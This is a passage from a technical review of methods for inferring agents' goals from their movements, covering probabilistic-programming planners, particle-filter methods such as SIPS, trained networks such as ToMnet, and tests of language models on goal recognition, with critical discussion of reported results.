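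For each map, the program ran 480 separate chains of 1,000 proposals, which made 480,000 planner calls that each grew ten trees, so the method takes a lot of computation. It computes a plan for every guess instead of a value for every state. Which takes less computation depends on the size of the map and the number of guesses. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues claim that path planners scale better, which is plausible, but they did not test this by running an MDP method.

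In the second example, the planner tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go through a waypoint, which can be anywhere on the map. This resembles the subgoal model M3 with κ at 0.5. Nobody can predict the path without knowing the waypoint, so cascading resimulation keeps proposing detours in the wrong places.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 runs of this planner to propose whether there was a waypoint and where. The network learned to put waypoints near the bend in the observed path. The planner still makes its thousands of other choices, which works because the rest of the route varies little once the waypoint is fixed. With the network, the program took a median of 115 milliseconds per sample. Across several test paths, it reached roughly correct results in 100 to 300 milliseconds, while cascading resimulation needed 10 to 30 seconds for similar accuracy.

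That is a large gain, but "real-time" needs some qualification. Each sample is a single guess at the goal, and the published pictures contain 960 of them. Generating them one after another would take nearly two minutes, though the chains are independent and could run in parallel. The network was also trained for one map and one starting point, so a new building would need a new network. The quick samples came from chains of at most ten proposals, far too few to rely on the proof about long-run behaviour, so their accuracy depends on how good the network is. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues checked that accuracy against chains of 30,000 proposals, but only by counting the samples in each cell of a five-by-five grid.

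For the third example, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues filmed two collaborators walking among tables and used the program to infer whether they were going to the same place. The model has a yes-or-no variable for a shared destination and calls the planner separately for each walker. In the sequence where the walkers meet, the inferred probability of a shared destination was 0.63 after a short stretch and 0.82 after a longer one. In a sequence where they part, none of the program's samples had a shared destination.

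Thirty people watched the same video of two people approaching each other and judged over time how likely the two were to have different destinations. Their judgements moved in the same direction as the program's. Nobody had adjusted the model to fit them, which counts in its favour, but the comparison covers only one video and establishes only that the direction matched. The program's probabilities match 38 and 49 out of 60 chains, which would give each a standard error of 0.05 or 0.06, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

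The program applied the same model to two simulated cars. At first it assigned a probability of about one half to both cars heading for the centre of the map. When one stopped and the other drove on, it inferred that they had different destinations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test real cars, and their planner considers only obstacles and distance, not turning circles, lanes or traffic rules. The example therefore shows that the code can run on another map, but does not show that it can predict what drivers will do.

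The last example, in the appendix, shows how to infer a goal and a belief together. A wall divides the map in half, with a passage above it and another below. The simulated agent goes from the right half to the upper left corner by the lower passage, although the upper one would be shorter. The program allows for the possibility that the agent believes in an extra obstacle of unknown position, length and angle, and plans each path around it. From the agent's motion, the program can infer that the agent thinks something is blocking the upper passage, but not the obstacle's exact shape.

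The model needs only a few extra lines of code for this, and no POMDP, because the agent's belief never changes. Modeling an agent that went to look at the upper passage, found it open and used it would take a model like the one for the food trucks. The example also tests joint inference only partly, because the agent reaches its goal and stops there, which makes the goal certain and leaves only the belief to infer.

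Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the examples "quite preliminary" for robotics, driving and reconnaissance, and ask for more tests of both the inference and the models. That seems right. The paper's strongest contribution is the mathematics for doing Bayesian inference with a planner whose likelihood nobody can calculate. It offers very little evidence that people or vehicles move like a random-tree planner.

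### Gen and a less rigid walk

Much of the later work uses Gen, a probabilistic programming system that Marco Cusumano-Towner created with Vikash Mansinghka's MIT Probabilistic Computing Project. In his thesis, *Gen* (2020), he argues that systems that automate inference are too restrictive for many applications, while writing the inference by hand leads to errors. Gen automates low-level operations such as sampling and computing densities, and its users combine these into their own inference methods.

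Gen's *Tutorial* rebuilds the 2017 agent with importance sampling, a simpler method. The program guesses several destinations at random, plans a path to each, and picks one with a probability that depends on how well its path fits the observations. With 50 guesses per sample, the results are reasonable but slow to produce. If the plausible destinations cover a tenth of the map, 50 guesses will almost always include one of them, but five will miss them all 59% of the time.

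The tutorial therefore uses a rule that favours destinations in the direction of travel and corrects for this bias in the weights. For an agent moving up the map, the rule puts 88% of guesses in the upper three-fifths of the map, compared with 60% for blind guessing. With five guesses per sample, this makes the results "somewhat more accurate". A crude rule can evidently help, though much less than the network that learned to find waypoints. As an exercise, readers can add a second door to the room and see the inferred destinations change, as in the drone example.

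The assumption of constant speed is a more serious problem for real data. A pedestrian who stops to tie a shoelace falls behind schedule and stays behind, so every later observation counts against the correct route. *Gen2DAgentMotion.jl* (2020), a package from the same group, probcomp, relaxes this assumption. At each time step, the simulated agent may advance to the next position on its route, skip one or stay where it is. The package uses dynamic programming to add up the probabilities of all the ways to match the observations to the route. Its documentation also suggests chaining several routes through waypoints, or treating the map as unknown.

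Gen has uses beyond goal inference. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *New AI programming language goes beyond deep learning* (2019) mentions a collaboration with MIT Lincoln Laboratory on aerial robots for disaster relief, but no system that infers where people are going. Later goal-inference research with Gen mostly replaced the random trees with planners that search through symbolic states. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) uses such a planner and also updates its inferences as the agent moves.

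In the 2017 method of nested inference, the program must calculate the probability of each guess under q, which rules out making the guesses with a complicated search procedure. Lew, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2022), in *Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables*, remove this requirement by estimating q as well, with another layer of inference. That layer can have a layer of its own, and so on until the program reaches probabilities it can calculate. Since q is in the denominator, the program needs an unbiased estimate of 1/q rather than of q. They tested the approach on problems such as grouping astronomical data and cleaning hospital records, so its value for goal inference is still an open question.

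### Agents that plan around each other

The drone in the first example moved without regard to whether anyone was watching. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) considers a runner who is trying not to be seen. A chaser with a 45-degree field of view moves through a map of Bremen. The runner travels between two of ten locations, and the chaser doesn't know which two. The runner knows where the chaser is, but not where it will go next.

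At each step, the chaser's program uses a random-tree planner to generate routes the chaser might take. For each of these, it generates routes for the runner, and for each of those, a route the runner might expect the chaser to take. It gives a runner's route a lower weight the longer the runner would be in view, counting both the chaser's past movements and the simulated future ones. Not having seen the runner therefore lowers the probability of routes through places the chaser has already watched. The program then favours chaser routes that would keep the runner in sight on the runner's likely routes, takes one step and plans again.

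Seaman and colleagues ran 50 simulated pursuits for each combination of two chasers and two runners. The simple runner takes whatever route the planner produces, and the evasive runner tries to avoid the chaser. The table shows how often the chaser detected the runner.

| | Simple runner | Evasive runner |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser that expects a simple runner | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Chaser that expects an evasive runner | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

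The chaser that expected a simple runner tended to wait in the centre of the map, because most short routes cross it, and the evasive runner went around the edge. Expecting evasion helped against the evasive runner and did not hurt against the simple one. The improvement from 18 to 28 is about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. The test was also about as favourable as possible, because the evasive runners came from the same program that the better chaser used to simulate them, whereas a human fugitive might not plan with random trees.

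The computation grows quickly with each level of reasoning. To study how best to divide the work between levels, Seaman and colleagues simulated 2,048 runner routes for every step of a 28-step pursuit, or about 57,000 per pursuit. Seventy pursuits took just over four million planner calls.

### From routes to whole tasks

A robot watching somebody put utensils in a pot needs to infer more than where the utensils are going, because the person may also be trying to place them upright or in order of size. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a task and motion planner as a probabilistic model of the person. Given a goal, the planner first chooses a sequence of steps, such as picking up the spatula and placing it in the pot, and then finds suitable grasps and movements. A model trained on images and text proposes explanations of the demonstration as short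 computer programs, and the method uses the planner to score them.

The exact likelihood is again intractable, because it requires a sum over a typically infinite set of step sequences and an integral over all the ways to carry out each one. Zandonati and colleagues replace it with a score. For each of a limited number of step sequences, the planner samples many movements and averages exp(−β × cost) over them, counting failed attempts as zero. A sequence with many low-cost ways to succeed therefore scores higher than one that works only with a single lucky movement. The program then compares the sequence the person used with others that would have achieved the same goal.

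A further correction accounts for constraints on the movement. If someone carries a mug upright to a coaster, the goals "put the mug on the coaster" and "put it there upright" both fit. Few of the movements that achieve the first goal would keep the mug upright by chance, so the observed movement is much more probable under the second. The program estimates how much more probable by calculating what share of the efficient movements for the looser goal also satisfy the stricter one.

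On a real robot arm, the method raised the success rate on new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three, compared with systems that planned from the image-and-text model's proposals without this kind of scoring. This is much stronger practical evidence than anything in the 2017 paper, although the comparison doesn't separate the planner's contribution from that of the repeated rounds of proposals. Zandonati and colleagues describe the score's correction for constraints as an approximation that depends on the algorithm, so, unlike with nested inference, more computing time wouldn't necessarily bring the results closer to the true posterior. Their robot also learns from completed demonstrations, whereas an observer of a partial trajectory has to infer the goal before the utensils are in the pot.

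## How can goals be inferred during the movement, even when the agent plans badly?

People often plan badly. They set off without their keys and have to go back for them, or lock themselves out and never get in. Most of the methods described so far score a goal by how efficient the observed path would be for an agent pursuing it, and this score can be badly wrong in both cases.

In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues study bad planning with a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block the way to some gems, and each key can open only one door. The observer sees the whole maze and has to work out which gem the agent wants.

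Suppose the yellow gem is straight ahead and the blue one is behind a door. The agent wants the blue gem, but it walks five squares past the key it needs before turning back. When it turns, the detour is 0 for yellow and 10 for blue (five squares there and five back). With β = 1, the detour weight makes blue about 22,000 times less probable than yellow. Each step back adds 2 to yellow's detour and leaves blue's unchanged, so the two goals become equally probable only when the agent is back at the key. Most people watching would switch to blue several steps earlier.

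The softmax rule has a related problem. It gives every step its own chance of error, so it can explain the walk back as a series of small mistakes by an agent that still wants the yellow gem.

A mistake that the agent can't undo is worse. If the agent wants the blue gem but wastes its only key and can no longer reach that gem, the shortest route to it counts as infinitely long, so the detour weight of the true goal is exactly zero. If the agent can still reach the yellow gem, the observer becomes certain that it wants yellow.

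### An agent that plans a little at a time

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues call their method Sequential Inverse Plan Search, or SIPS. It assumes an agent with limited patience for planning, which does the following:

1. It draws a random search budget, the number of possible states it will examine before it acts.
2. It searches forward from where it is. It tends to examine states with a low value of f, which is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining cost. The probability of choosing a state is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ sets how haphazard the search is. In the maze, the rough estimate is the distance to the gem, ignoring any doors.
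3. If it finds a way to the gem, it has a complete plan. If the budget runs out first, it settles for a partial plan that leads to the last state it chose.
4. It follows the plan without thinking further. When the plan ends or something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and searches again.

In most of the tests, the agent makes a random draw after each state it examines, which gives "continue" with probability 0.95 and "stop" otherwise. The search ends at the second "stop". The average budget is 38 states, but about one search in ten covers fewer than ten. An agent with a small budget may head straight for a gem without noticing that it needs another key.

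One short search can send the agent a long way in the wrong direction, so a single unlucky search can explain a long detour, whereas the softmax rule would require a separate error at every step. The assumption also reduces the observer's computation, because the observer doesn't have to plan the whole route in advance if the agent doesn't.

### Tracking goals and partial plans together

An exact posterior would require a sum over every budget and every partial plan the agent might have had. SIPS approximates it with a particle filter. Each particle is a guess at the goal together with a simulated agent that is pursuing it. When a new observation arrives, the program updates the particles:

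1. It moves each simulated agent one step along its plan, and runs a new search only for those whose plans have run out.
2. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if the real agent were where the simulated one is. The tests assume position errors with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so a simulated agent that is one square off loses a factor of about 3,000 compared with one in the right place.
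3. It checks how many particles still matter by calculating the effective sample size, 1 / Σw², where the w are the weights after scaling them to add up to 1. If one of ten particles has a weight of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, the effective sample size is only 1.2. When it falls below a quarter of the number of particles, the program resamples, which means drawing a new set in proportion to the weights.

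Resampling concentrates computation on promising guesses, but it can delete every particle that has the true goal. Later evidence could not then restore that goal. SIPS therefore has an optional fourth step, called rejuvenation, which proposes changes to the particles after resampling. Some proposals replace the goal, favouring goals close to the agent's latest position, and simulate a new agent from the start. Others keep the goal, find roughly where the simulated path diverged from the observed one, and plan again from there. The program accepts or rejects each proposal with the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

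### The wasted key

In one example, the agent wants a blue gem behind more than one door. It picks up a key, but SIPS is still uncertain which of the three gems is the goal. The agent then walks past the door to the red gem, which makes red unlikely. It ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze, turns towards the first door on the way to the blue gem and unlocks it. This uses its only key, so it can't reach any gem, but SIPS correctly infers that it wanted the blue one.

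An agent's mistake can be evidence of its goal. No efficient agent would use its only key on that door, whichever gem it wanted. But suppose a third of hasty agents that want the blue gem would do so, because their search ends before they notice the next door, compared with one in fifty of those that want either of the other gems. With equal priors, the probability that an agent that opens the door wants the blue gem is 0.89. The observer only needs to believe that an agent that wanted the blue gem might have made this plan, even if the plan couldn't work.

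The other methods fail here. A softmax observer favoured the red gem, which took less time to reach, and its probabilities stopped changing once the agent was stuck. The detour weight did not raise the probability of the blue gem when the agent turned towards the door. After the failure, it gave all three gems equal probability again, although it had already ruled out red. In a second example, where the yellow gem was still within reach after the failure, it converged on yellow.

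### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues compared SIPS with these methods on four tasks. In Taxi, the agent drives a passenger across a small grid. This version of Block Words has five possible words, and in Intrusion Detection a hacker attacks up to ten servers. For agents that planned badly, the table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when three quarters of the movement was visible, and the average computing time per step.

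| Task | SIPS | Softmax, random states | Softmax, inside information | Detour weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals, 125 states) | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 79%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals, about 10⁵ states) | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Block Words (5 goals, about 10⁵ states) | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals, about 10³⁰ states) | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

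Both softmax methods compute the values of states in advance. The first picks states at random, which works only when there are few of them. The second is given the states that the test agents will visit, so nobody could use it in practice.

SIPS is far better than the usable softmax method on the three larger tasks. But the detour weight is the most accurate method on all four tasks, even though the test agents planned exactly as SIPS assumes. However, it needs an optimal plan for every goal at every step, which took 3 to 12 times as long. The average time for SIPS on Intrusion Detection combines a start-up time of nearly seven minutes with about four seconds per step after that.

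The table also provides little evidence about wasted keys. Most of the tasks don't allow irreversible mistakes, and these runs left out rejuvenation, which SIPS needs for badly failed plans. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues found rejuvenation hard to tune and potentially slow. The evidence that SIPS can handle failure therefore comes from a few chosen examples, and its speed was measured on a simpler version without rejuvenation.

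Wrong assumptions about the agent can make SIPS less accurate. In the maze, it ranked the true gem first 73% of the time when its assumptions were right, but only 53% when the agents searched 8 states on average and SIPS assumed 38. Hasty agents behave more randomly, which could also make their goals harder to infer, but SIPS scored 73% on the same agents when it assumed the right average, so the wrong assumption seems to have caused the drop. SIPS did better with real people, even though nobody knew how they planned. Five volunteers each played 15 rounds of the maze and 15 of Block Words, and SIPS ranked their true goals first 79% and 73% of the time, respectively.

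### Comparison with human judgements

A small pilot study compared SIPS with human observers on ten maze paths, six of them inefficient or failed. There were eight observers according to the paper's main text and five according to its supplement. The correlation with the observers' average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the softmax method with inside information. On one path where the agent went back for a key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80, and the softmax method still gave the yellow gem a high probability after the agent had turned round.

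*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test and adds two kinds of mistake to the model. The agent may carry out an action it didn't plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, or it may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In one Block Words example, the agent wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", because it is fewer moves away from "paer".

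The full model correlated at 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people in the maze, and at 0.86 with those of 27 people in Block Words. In the maze, when the agent wasted its key, people identified the gem it wanted, although they knew the agent could never reach it. At the same moment, the softmax model lowered the probability that this gem was the goal.

The softmax model did slightly better than the full one on maze paths where the agent took a few false steps. It also did well on short-sighted plans in Block Words, which Alanqary and colleagues attribute to the agent having to undo only one or two moves. Modelling small slips as random errors in single steps is apparently good enough, but modelling the search matters when a mistake is long or permanent.

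People could infer an agent's goal without understanding its mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether anything had gone wrong, 81% in the maze task and 70% in Block Words noticed that the agent had made a mistake. But participants correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

### Inferring a goal from a single snapshot

Sometimes the observer sees no movement at all, only where the agent is at one moment. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer the goal by considering how the agent could have got there. If x is the state in the snapshot, the likelihood is

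P(x | G) = Σ P(path | G) × 1 / length of path

where the sum runs over all paths to G, from any possible start, that pass through x. The factor of 1/length comes from the same assumption as in the cooking model, that the observer is equally likely to look at any point on the path.

For example, suppose someone came in through a door and has walked four steps along the only route to either the kitchen or the meeting room. The kitchen is now two steps away and the meeting room eight. The complete paths are six and twelve steps long, so the kitchen is twice as probable, even though the path so far is equally efficient for both rooms.

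Lopez-Brau and colleagues earlier estimated this sum by simulating complete journeys and discarding those that missed x. They used over 300,000 simulations per goal on a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues instead start from x, simulating the agent's future forwards to the goal and tracing its past backwards. When tracing back, they favour earlier positions from which the agent would probably have moved to the current one, and use weights to correct for this preference. They stop going back at random, and a further weight corrects for the paths this cuts short. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back to the lamps because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera.

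With this method, ten samples per goal gave results close to those from 1,000. Chandra and colleagues describe it as up to 30,000 times more efficient than the earlier work, but that figure compares numbers of samples rather than running times, and it depends on how many samples the earlier team chose to use. On the same small grid, with ten simulations each, the old method's error was only about two and a half times the new method's. Sampling errors usually halve when the number of samples quadruples, which suggests that the old method would need about six times as many samples to match the new one there.

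The gain is much larger on harder problems. In one task, someone leaves a half-built tower of letters because of a fire alarm, and the observer has to infer which blocks the person touched. The old method sometimes failed to produce any usable path in 1,000 attempts, while the new one gave sensible answers with ten samples.

Three experiments with 200 participants each compared the method with human judgements on the small grid, a maze with keys and the block towers, and found strong correlations in all three. For instance, if the snapshot shows an agent next to a green key, both people and the program infer that it wants the blue gem the key would help it reach. The program still has to calculate a likelihood for every candidate goal, so a long list of goals would slow it down.

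### How fast the inference has become

The word-guessing program by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) is a much faster version of SIPS that generates candidate goals itself. On a laptop, it took 0.08 seconds per action with two particles and 0.95 seconds with 50, while exact inference over all the words took 7.3 seconds. The program also gave the true word a slightly higher average probability than exact inference did (0.18 compared with 0.15). Both methods used the same model of the agent, so the improvement probably came from proposals that happened to suit the test words.

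Using so few particles makes single runs unreliable. With two particles, the standard deviation of the true word's probability was 0.22, larger than the probability itself, and with 50 it was 0.05. The program also finds rare goals late. When the word was "chump", exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two moves before the end, but the two-particle program mostly missed it until the last move, as did most people.

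Observers can work faster still if they assume that the agent knows an efficient route. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) tracks 45 candidate goals on a grid of 81 by 61 squares. The agent follows the softmax rule but may change its goal at any step, like the agent in model M2. The program also infers β as the agent moves, by keeping a probability distribution over the possible values of β for each goal. An update, including a forecast of the next 20 steps, took an average of 1.67 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

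In 500 simulated runs with changing goals, the program assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.17 for a version with a fixed goal and a fixed β. Allowing only the goal to change raised the probability to 0.31, while inferring only β didn't help. The test was easier because the simulated agents followed the same equations as the model, but Yin and colleagues also demonstrated the program on a flying drone and a four-legged robot.

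Much of this speed comes from calculating the shortest distances in advance. With 45 goals and fewer than 5,000 squares, the program needs at most about 220,000 distances. In a maze with keys, the distances also depend on which keys the agent holds and which doors are open. The hacking task has 10³⁰ states, too many for a program to list. This method would also fail for an agent that had locked itself out, for the same reason that the detour weight fails.

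*Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2025) describes a program that infers an agent's goal without a list of possible goals. Each of its 1,200 particles is a guess at the goal's position, its size and the arrival time. The particles don't have to include guesses about the agent's movements, because the program assumes that the agent steers steadily towards the goal and tracks this motion with a standard formula, the Kalman filter. In 100 simulated runs, the program settled on the goal after 3.3 seconds on average, although the agents had at least 20 seconds to arrive. The final error in the goal's position was 0.23 metres, but by then the agent was close to its goal. The simulations had no obstacles, and the agents moved exactly as the program assumed.

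*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) speeds up sampling with a trained network that draws 1,000 guesses at an opponent's objective in about 7 milliseconds. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter in robots that help people, and widens the choice of goals by using large pretrained models to generate new candidates during the task.

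## Can trained networks and language models replace an explicit planning model?

Almost every observer described so far contains a model of how agents choose their movements and runs it for each candidate goal. The alternative is to collect many movements whose goals are known and train a neural network to turn a movement directly into a probability for each goal. Training takes a lot of computation, but each inference afterwards takes a single pass through the network. Researchers call this amortised inference because the computation used in training is spread over many later inferences.

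In the ideal case, a trained network gives the same answer as an explicit planning model, because a network trained to maximise the log probability of the true goal scores best on average when it outputs the exact posterior for the population in its training data. But it learns the prior and the likelihood together. If all the recordings from an office were made at lunchtime, the network will favour the kitchen in the evening too. To correct this, an engineer has to work out what prior the recordings implied and divide it out.

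### ToMnet and its successors

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues introduced this approach in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) with a network called ToMnet. They trained it on many simulated agents so that it could learn what the agents had in common and then adjust quickly to a new one. One part of the network summarises an agent's earlier journeys as a list of numbers, and another does the same for the current journey so far. A third part combines both summaries with the current scene to predict the agent's next action and which object it will take.

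In the goal tests, agents moved around small mazes with four coloured objects. Most agents strongly preferred one object, but a fifth of them faced such a high penalty for moving that they generally took whichever was closest. ToMnet could distinguish the two types from a single earlier journey. If an agent had gone a long way for the orange object, the network predicted that it would do so again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the network predicted that it would probably take a nearby one again. The network had no programmed rule for weighing movement penalties against preferences.

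ToMnet also predicted the effects of some false beliefs. In one test, the agents could see only the 5 by 5 squares around them, and the objects sometimes swapped places out of their sight. The network's input showed the swap, but it predicted that the agent would still head for its target's old location, even when its training had included no swaps. However, the network may only have learnt that things far from an agent have little effect on its next step. It also somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect the agents.

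Rabinowitz and colleagues did not compare ToMnet with human judgements, and their observer always saw the whole maze. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), a successor called ToMnet+ also infers an agent's social network and predicts where the agent wants to go with over 80% accuracy. A network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) learns from labelled intentions in a cooking game, such as picking up an onion.

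### Separate outputs for beliefs and desires

The numbers inside ToMnet have no fixed meaning, so a user can't change one to see what an agent would do if it thought a café was closed. Doering and colleagues designed their 2026 network to allow such changes. The simulated pedestrians in their study walk among 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. For each journey, the simulator picks a category, then a place in it that the pedestrian believes is open, and generates a nearly shortest path there.

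The network receives ten earlier journeys by the same pedestrian, five recent ones and the current partial trajectory. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences from the earlier journeys, and their beliefs by comparing the earlier journeys with the recent ones. For example, someone who has stopped going to a café they used to visit regularly may think it has closed. The last stage predicts the destination using only these two estimates and a summary of the current path.

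Doering and colleagues trained the network on 2,040 journeys by 15 pedestrians. The table shows how often each method ranked the true destination first for new pedestrians with unfamiliar combinations of false beliefs. The inverse planner uses a softmax likelihood and a prior based on how often the pedestrian visited each place.

| Method | 25% of path | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | 29.8% | 39.8% | 58.3% | 94.2% |
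| Network with separate beliefs and desires | 17.3% | 38.0% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| Same training labels, no separation | 17.5% | 28.8% | 40.9% | 44.9% |
| Network that sees only the current path | 10.4% | 27.5% | 41.0% | 43.8% |
| Visit frequency alone | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% |

Doering and colleagues treat inverse planning as an approximate upper limit here because the simulated pedestrians walk much as its likelihood assumes, which real pedestrians might not. Still, in the last column, where the pedestrian has arrived, the network's prediction is correct only 56% of the time. The network averages over all the steps of the path, which reduces the weight of the final one, and its input doesn't indicate that the walk is over. A different design could probably fix this.

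For familiar pedestrians with familiar patterns of belief, the network was slightly ahead of inverse planning when 40% to 60% of the path was visible. At the halfway point it led by 36.3% to 34.8%, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance in a test of 480 journeys. For new pedestrians with familiar patterns of belief, inverse planning led by 40.4% to 36.1% at the halfway point.

Separating beliefs from desires did not reduce accuracy, but the belief estimates are weak. The network correctly classified 76.1% of places as believed open or closed. Always answering "open" would be right at least 79% of the time, since each pedestrian thinks at most five of the 24 places are closed. But that strategy would never detect a false belief, and the training gave false beliefs extra weight. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy on destinations by less than one percentage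 point.

The separate estimates do allow what-if questions. Replacing a pedestrian's inferred preferences with a preference for food shifts the predictions towards places to eat. Changing the inferred beliefs so that the pedestrian thinks the true destination is closed has a much smaller effect, lowering that destination's probability by an average of 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. When Doering and colleagues had the simulator choose a new destination for a pedestrian with the edited beliefs or preferences, its choice matched the network's top prediction in only 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the test.

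### Language models without special training

Language models learn from large amounts of text about what people do and why, so they might recognise goals without any training on the task. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on planning problems about stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages and operating robots at a dock. Each model received the rules, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions in order. It had to score each goal, name the highest-scoring goal or goals, and then explain its answer. The paper compared the models with a landmark method, which calculates what share of a goal's necessary steps the agent has already taken.

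An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among those named, so naming many goals helped. Precision, the second number in each cell, corrects for this by measuring how often a random pick from the named goals would be right.

| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% | 100% | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% / 39% | 69% / 64% | 99% / 89% | 3–4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% / 28% | 77% / 54% | 97% / 94% | 98–134 |
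| GPT-5.4 | 47% / 15% | 45% / 32% | 79% / 66% | 15–17 |
| GPT-4o | 44% / 16% | 36% / 23% | 45% / 32% | 9–11 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% / 3% | 7% / 6% | 25% / 24% | 500–620 |

When few actions are visible, a random pick from GPT-OSS's answers would have been right less often than one from the landmark method's. GPT-OSS seems to do much better there because it named 4.9 goals on average, while the landmark method named only 1.3. With every action visible, GPT-OSS was slightly more precise than the landmark method. GPT-4o hardly benefited from more evidence. Its accuracy on the campus problems was 100% throughout, which Gusmão and colleagues take as a sign that general knowledge is enough there. But each of those problems had only two candidate goals, and with 10% of the actions visible GPT-4o named 1.9 of them on average, so it rarely ruled either one out.

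The difference between GPT-OSS and GPT-4o may partly reflect how much text each generates before answering. GPT-OSS generated between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, and GPT-4o about 900. But more text doesn't guarantee a better answer, since Qwen generated the most and often returned no answer.

Some of the failures may be due to the prompt, which did not mention that actions could be missing. In one case, GPT-OSS identified that the listed actions couldn't follow one another and gave every goal the same score. Qwen sometimes labeled the sequence impossible and stopped. The prompt also specified scores before reasons, and Gusmão and colleagues suggest testing the reverse order. The results cover only four models and one prompt, so they don't set a limit on what language models can do.

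### A learned policy in place of the planner

A network can replace the planner without changing the rest of the calculation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, can produce a policy that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the policy takes the goal as an input, the observer can use it to get the probability of each observed action under each goal, then add the log probabilities for a goal to get that goal's log likelihood.

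*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to infer the goals of several agents at once. Four agents work in two pairs, and each pair builds a tower of two to four blocks from its own set of seven. The observer has to infer who is working with whom and which tower each pair is building. With 1,092 possible towers per pair and six ways to assign the agents, there are 6 × 1,092², or about 7.15 million, hypotheses. An earlier method, GRAQL, trained a separate policy or value function for each goal, whereas this one uses a single network that takes the team and the goal as inputs.

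The score for one pair doesn't depend on what the other pair is building, so the program can keep a running score for each combination of pair and tower, 13,104 in all, and add two of them to score a complete hypothesis. For each way of assigning the agents, no hypothesis can score higher than the sum of the two pairs' best scores. If that limit is no higher than the tenth-best score found so far, the program skips the assignment. It can also use a limit from an earlier step, because log probabilities are never positive, so scores can only fall as more actions arrive.

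At the final step, the program built ten complete hypotheses instead of 7.15 million and found the same top ten as an exhaustive search. Total running time fell by a factor of only 2.4 to 2.9, because the program still had to update many of the pair scores.

The program's final answer was correct in all 20 test runs, which used five trajectories at each of four levels of random error. Without errors, it identified the pairs after an average of 1.6 steps but the towers only after 6.4, shortly before the agents completed the task at 7.0. The pairs were probably easy to identify because each had its own blocks, so touching a block revealed an agent's team. The observer saw every action, and the program was compared only with other versions of itself, so the test provides little evidence about how a learned policy compares with a planner.

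### Hybrids of language models and Bayes' rule

In another kind of hybrid, a language model supplies something that a designer would otherwise write by hand, such as the map, the candidate goals or the likelihoods. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, use one to describe the world. Their scenarios are short texts about Alice, a game-show contestant who is trying to reach one of three trophies. The program works as follows:

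1. GPT-3.5 translates the text into code that specifies where things are, which keys open which doors and what Alice has done.
2. The program draws a map that fits the description.
3. A route-finding algorithm calculates the cost of reaching each trophy after each possible action, and the softmax rule turns these costs into likelihoods.
4. Bayes' rule combines the likelihoods with a prior that is inversely proportional to the cost of reaching each trophy, much like the prior that fitted people's expectations in Sokoban.

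In one scenario, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver one three steps south and the bronze one five steps south. The prior probabilities are 0.48 for gold, 0.32 for silver and 0.19 for bronze. Alice walks four steps south, past the silver trophy, so going to silver would now mean a detour of two steps and going to gold a detour of eight. With the detour weight (a simpler likelihood than NIPE's) and β = 1, the probability of bronze rises to 0.82. People and NIPE also strongly favoured bronze. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when asked directly, favoured silver, although walking past it is strong evidence that Alice doesn't want it.

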